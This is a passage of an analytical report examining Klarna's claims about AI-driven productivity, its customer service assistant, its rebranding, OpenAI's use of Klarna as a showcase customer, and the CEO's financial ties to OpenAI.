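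Klarna offered average revenue per employee as a measure of productivity. It rose by 73% in a year, from 4 million to 7 million kronor, and Klarna (2024) credited AI with making each employee more efficient. But a drop from 5,000 to 3,800 employees raises revenue per employee by 32% even if revenue stays the same. Revenue also grew by 27% in the first half of 2024, helped by expansion in the United States and by Klarna earning more on each purchase. Those two changes together account for most of the increase.

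AI may deserve part of the credit if it allowed Klarna to manage with fewer people. The ratio doesn't show whether it did, because it rises at any company that stops hiring while its sales grow. It also excludes the replacement of customer service agents, because they were never Klarna employees.

The savings that Klarna attributed to AI in its prospectus were small compared with its costs. The Information listed $39 million in 2024 from the customer service assistant, $4.8 million from a tool that automated an engineering task, and about $5 million on marketing in the first quarter. These total about $49 million, or less than 2% of Klarna's total expenses of $2.9 billion. The list may well be incomplete, because an hour saved by a lawyer doesn't appear in the accounts unless Klarna then spends less on lawyers.

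Savings did not rise with the share of staff using the tools either. Fintech Takes calculated from Klarna's prospectus that spending on customer service and operations fell by $47 million in 2023 and by $37 million in 2024. The larger fall came in 2023, before Klarna launched its customer service assistant and when, for much of the year, at most half the staff used the tools daily.

### Everyone, or the roles that need it?

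Aaron MacPherson, a consultant, doubted that a whole company should have these tools. He told American Banker in 2023 that their usefulness depended on a person's role, and that managers should find out which employees AI would help most and train them to use it. He said that giving it to someone in the wire room, where a bank handles money transfers, would probably lower productivity by distracting them from their main job.

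Aaron Press, an analyst at the research firm IDC, similarly thought generative AI suited customer service and product recommendations, where language matters and mistakes do little harm. He considered it a poor fit for payment messages, which need more precision, and for risk models, whose decisions must be explained.

Siemiatkowski did not reply to either of them, but he argued the opposite to Sequoia Capital. He said the technology was so new that people had to build things with it to learn what it was good for. His example was the staff interviewer. Start-ups now sell similar products, and he conceded that Klarna might buy one today, but he was "so happy" it had built its own because employees applied what they had learned to other projects.

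The dispute helper is the strongest evidence for his view. A team that happened to be interested produced it within two months, and its work led to the customer service assistant. MacPherson could answer that a manager looking for slow, document-heavy work with a permanent backlog would have picked disputes too. But Klarna's approach did not require anyone to choose correctly in advance, which was useful in early 2023, when hardly any company had experience to go on. However, Klarna has published nothing on what the less successful projects cost.

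In December 2024 Siemiatkowski said that about 200 people at Klarna were using AI for their core work, according to Fortune (2024). That was about 6% of its 3,500 staff, four months after the 96% figure in the prospectus. The small share fits MacPherson's expectation that a few roles would benefit far more than the rest. But Siemiatkowski did not define core work, so it is unclear whether the 200 would include a lawyer who starts every contract with a ChatGPT draft.

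## How Siemiatkowski and OpenAI presented Klarna

Klarna began to call itself an AI company while many of its staff were still trying the tools for the first time. It described itself as a "retail bank, payments, and shopping service" when it announced its ChatGPT plugin in March 2023, and as an "AI-powered payments network" by the end of August.

Klarna's business had hardly changed in those five months. Its plugin could not take payments, at most half its staff used AI every day, and the customer service assistant was still half a year away. With the new description, Siemiatkowski was mostly saying where he wanted the company to go.

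Klarna later went back to calling itself a "bank". Its May 2026 release on the Shopping Search app described it as a "global digital bank and flexible payments provider" and used "AI-powered" only in the standard company description at the bottom. In November 2026 Klarna called itself "the everyday finance network", even though it was announcing an AI assistant. Klarna has not explained these changes. One likely reason is that Siemiatkowski wanted to turn Klarna into a bank in the United States too, as he said in Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024). Another is that "AI-powered" no longer set a company apart by 2026.

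### "AI-first" and "AI tigers"

The label "AI-first" seems to have come from journalists. Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025), in *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski's blunt truths about Klarna's AI-first future*, called Siemiatkowski a standard-bearer for AI-first companies, and that autumn Fore, in *AI enabled Klarna to halve its workforce*, called him an "AI-first CEO". Neither quoted him using the term, and it is unclear when, if ever, he first applied it to Klarna.

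In February 2024, Siemiatkowski told Garfinkle that companies might soon emerge that used AI to bring in a lot of revenue per employee, and that people might call them "AI tigers". Asked whether Klarna wanted to be one, he replied, "Well, of course."

In the round figures Siemiatkowski gave Sequoia Capital that year, Klarna had $2 billion of revenue and 4,000 employees, or $500,000 of revenue per employee. If AI let 2,000 people produce the same revenue, that figure would double, and most of the wages saved would become profit. A company that could then grow without hiring would keep much more of each extra dollar of revenue.

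This suited a company preparing to sell shares. In the same interview, Siemiatkowski said Klarna would probably list on the stock market in a few years. Two weeks later Hogg relayed a Bloomberg report that Klarna was talking to banks about listing as early as the third quarter of 2024, at a valuation of $20 billion, three times its 2022 low. Klarna declined to comment. It filed draft papers in November 2024 and listed in New York in September 2025.

 

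Investors usually pay more for a technology company's profits than for a bank's, because a bank needs capital for every loan and some borrowers don't repay. High revenue per employee made Klarna look more like a technology company. But revenue per employee is a poor measure for a lender, which can raise it by lending more to riskier customers.

Fortune reported that Siemiatkowski also had an AI-generated version of himself present Klarna's results in late 2024 to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs. The video got Klarna's results into the news, but it proved much less, because reading out a prepared script is a small part of running a bank.

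### OpenAI's model customer

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023, it named six early users, including PwC and Estée Lauder. Klarna was not on the list, but OpenAI quoted Siemiatkowski directly below it, along with managers at Asana and Canva. Siemiatkowski, the only chief executive of the three, described what Klarna hoped to achieve, saying it was "aimed at achieving a new level of employee empowerment". The two managers described what the product had already done for them, and the one at Asana said it saved an average of an hour of research a day.

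OpenAI later published a customer page about Klarna, which ends with an invitation to learn more about ChatGPT for business. The page is undated, but its staff figures match those Klarna published in May 2024.

Klarna appeared again in OpenAI's *AI in the Enterprise*, a guide for business customers that bases each of its seven lessons on one company. Klarna illustrates the third, "Start now and invest early". The guide is also undated. It mentions deep research, a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI launched in February 2025, and a copy was online by July, so this version dates from between those months.

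Both publications rely on the results of Klarna's customer service assistant, which Klarna first announced on 27 February 2024.

| | Customer page | *AI in the Enterprise* |
|---|---|---|
| Period | First month | "Within a few months" |
| Conversations | 2.3 million, two-thirds of service chats | Two-thirds of service chats |
| Equivalent work | 700 full-time agents | "Hundreds of agents" |
| Time to resolve a problem | Under 2 minutes, down from 11 | 2 minutes, down from 11 |
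| Customer satisfaction | On par with human agents | On par with human agents |
| Repeat inquiries | Down 25% | Not mentioned |
| Reach | 23 markets, over 35 languages | Not mentioned |
| Profit improvement | $40 million in 2024 (estimate) | $40 million, no year |

In 2025, OpenAI was still using figures from early 2024 and Klarna's May 2024 claim that 90% of its staff used AI in their daily work. It wrote that the assistant "is projected" to deliver $40 million, although that forecast was for 2024. Klarna's prospectus of March 2025 put the 2024 saving at $39 million, close to the forecast.

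OpenAI's lesson from Klarna was that the benefits of AI compound because a company that starts early learns from each project, which makes the next one easier. To show this, OpenAI would have needed results from at least two dates, or a comparison with a company that started later, but it had only one set of results, from the assistant's first month. Klarna's dispute helper, which led to the customer service assistant, would have been better evidence, but OpenAI left it out. OpenAI's lesson from the job site Indeed is more convincing because Indeed tested its old matching system against the new one and found that people started 20% more applications with the new one.

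OpenAI also shortened what Siemiatkowski had said. On the customer page, he praises the assistant, then warns about AI's "profound impact on society" and urges politicians to consider it carefully. In the guide, OpenAI kept only the opening sentence, about better service, more interesting work and better returns for investors.

### What the first-month figures measured

Klarna measured the assistant's performance itself, and its baseline figures are inconsistent. Its announcement said chats with human agents had taken 11 minutes, while Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital they had taken about 14. He may have been remembering a different period or average.

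Most of the time saved was the customer's. Siemiatkowski explained that human agents often had several chats open at once, so customers waited while the agent answered someone else. The AI replied immediately. The drop from 11 minutes to two therefore doesn't mean that Klarna saved nine minutes of paid work per chat.

The claim about 700 agents is easier to believe. Divided among 700 agents, 2.3 million conversations a month come to about 155 per agent per working day, or one every three minutes. An agent could keep up only by handling three or four 11-minute chats at a time all day. If agents actually handled fewer, the same conversations would require more than 700 of them, so Klarna does not seem to have counted every chat as work saved.

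The assistant looks better when measured by its share of chats than by the number of agents it replaced. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna normally needed 3,000 outside agents. The assistant took two-thirds of the chats but replaced less than a quarter of the agents. It probably handled the shorter and simpler conversations, and agents may also have spent much of their time on work outside chat. In the Sequoia interview, Siemiatkowski acknowledged that the assistant still did not resolve many complex queries well.

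He calculated the $40 million as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its customer service suppliers in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. The saving therefore depends on how realistic the budget was. He did not say whether he had subtracted OpenAI's fees or the cost of Klarna's engineers.

Siemiatkowski said the manuals Klarna had improved for the AI also helped its human agents do better work. Comparing the assistant with the old service therefore attributes some of the improvement from the manuals to the AI. To separate the two effects, Klarna would have had to compare the assistant with human agents using the new manuals on the same kinds of questions.

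### The hiring freeze and the return to human agents

Klarna stopped recruiting, except for engineers, in October 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left. A spokesperson told Hogg that AI did not directly explain that year's fall in headcount. Siemiatkowski later said that Klarna had gone from 7,400 employees to 3,000, as Fore reported. But it was already down to about 5,000 by August 2023, so more than half of the reduction, including the 2022 layoffs, came before the hiring freeze. Siemiatkowski also blamed his own overhiring for some of the losses that led to the cuts, according to Edgecliffe-Johnson.

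In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when organising customer service, which had resulted in "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting human agents again, and he expected a conversation with a real person to become "a VIP thing" that some customers would pay extra for. This was only a partial reversal, since he had said in 2024 that human agents would not disappear any time soon, and Klarna kept the assistant, whose work it later put at the equivalent of 800 agents. His admission about quality is still hard to reconcile with the claim that customer satisfaction was on par with that of human agents, unless service got worse after the first month or the satisfaction scores failed to measure some part of quality.

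*Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Siemiatkowski expected Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, without layoffs. About 20% of staff leave each year. At that rate, a workforce of 3,000 would shrink to 1,920 in two years if Klarna replaced nobody, so his forecast leaves room for considerable hiring. He thought the employees who deal with large retailers would remain essential because that business depends on personal relationships.

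In November 2026, Siemiatkowski said that the autumn's turbulence in AI-related technology shares had no direct effect on fintech shares like Klarna's (*Klarna-chefen oroas inte av honungsfällorna*, Dagens PS, 2026). Klarna's shares had fallen from $40 at the listing to $13.63. He was distinguishing them somewhat from AI shares, three years after Klarna adopted the "AI-powered" description.

### Siemiatkowski on jobs and society

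Siemiatkowski has said since early 2024 that AI will eliminate jobs, and that Klarna published the figure of 700 agents partly to make politicians notice. His favourite example is the European Union's translators in Brussels. He told Sequoia Capital that there were about 10,000 of them and that AI had made them almost redundant. He added that new jobs might appear elsewhere, but that a 55-year-old translator was not going to become a YouTube influencer.

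He nevertheless opposed stopping progress, because less democratic countries might go ahead anyway. That is a good argument against one country stopping alone, but it does not rule out an international agreement. He proposed instead that society support the people affected, since not all of them would be able to retrain. He did not say how much support they should get or who should pay for it.

Siemiatkowski said that, as far as he knew, none of Klarna's agents had lost their jobs, because the contractors who employed them had many other clients. The contractors would know better than he did. His reassurance also depended on those other clients not making the same change, while OpenAI was using Klarna's results to persuade companies to do so.

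Siemiatkowski's most urgent request to governments was for an electronic passport that would let people prove they were human. Klarna had made videos of an AI copy of him addressing merchants, and was about to send them to more than 1,000 of its largest merchants. He found the likeness convincing enough to worry about fraud. Electronic identification would let someone on a video call check that they were talking to the real person.

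He was less concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. He found talk of AGI ending the world fascinating at dinner, but said that a meteor might also hit him tomorrow, and advised people to learn about the technology instead of fearing it. The comparison works for a founder deciding whether to try ChatGPT, since that choice makes little difference to the danger. It works less well for governments and AI companies, because the way AI is built, unlike a meteor's path, depends on human decisions.

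His warnings became sharper. In June 2025 he said job losses could cause a recession, and that some Silicon Valley chief executives promised new jobs in public while telling him privately that "the jobs are gone", as Edgecliffe-Johnson reported. In 2026 he placed himself "more in Dario's camp", referring to Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs. But he also hoped for a "golden age" in which people could work less.

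His warnings that AI would soon replace office workers may well be sincere, as he has repeated them for years and been criticized for them. They also helped Klarna by reminding investors that the company was already operating with fewer office workers.

### His investments in AI

Siemiatkowski also had money in OpenAI through the investment company Flat Capital. *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski just added Elon Musk’s SpaceX to his portfolio* (Jungstedt, 2024) reports that he and his wife Nina founded the company in 2013 and control most of its votes. In 2023 Flat Capital invested $3.0 million directly in OpenAI. Its announcement is undated, but the latest asset value it gives is from 31 March 2023, so the company probably invested that spring or summer, within months of Siemiatkowski's meeting with Altman.

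Flat Capital later gained a second link to OpenAI. In December 2024 it invested about 34 million kronor in io Products, a hardware startup that OpenAI agreed to buy the following May. In *Flat confirms its previous investment of 34 MSEK in io Products* (2025), the company confirmed the investment but did not say what it would receive from the sale.

In October 2025 Flat Capital invested 38.5 million kronor in four American AI companies. It said in *Flat invests 38 MSEK in an AI portfolio* (2025) that it had received the opportunity "through its relationship with OpenAI". Its chief executive, Hanna Andreen, called it a unique chance to invest in young companies that OpenAI had relationships with.

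In April 2026 Flat Capital sold all its direct and indirect holdings in OpenAI, along with stakes in several other AI companies, for about 720 million kronor. These investments had cost it 193 million. It did not give a separate figure for OpenAI, and the indirect holding may have come from io.

For nearly three years, OpenAI used Siemiatkowski's words to win customers while he, as an investor, stood to gain from that new business. Neither OpenAI's customer page nor *AI in the Enterprise* mentions that his family's company owned part of OpenAI, which readers of his recommendation would reasonably want to know.

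But his interest in Klarna was much larger. After buying more shares in the summer or autumn of 2026, Flat Capital owned about 25.3 million, or 6.7% of the company. Although the share price had fallen since the listing, they were still worth roughly $345 million at the mid-November price.
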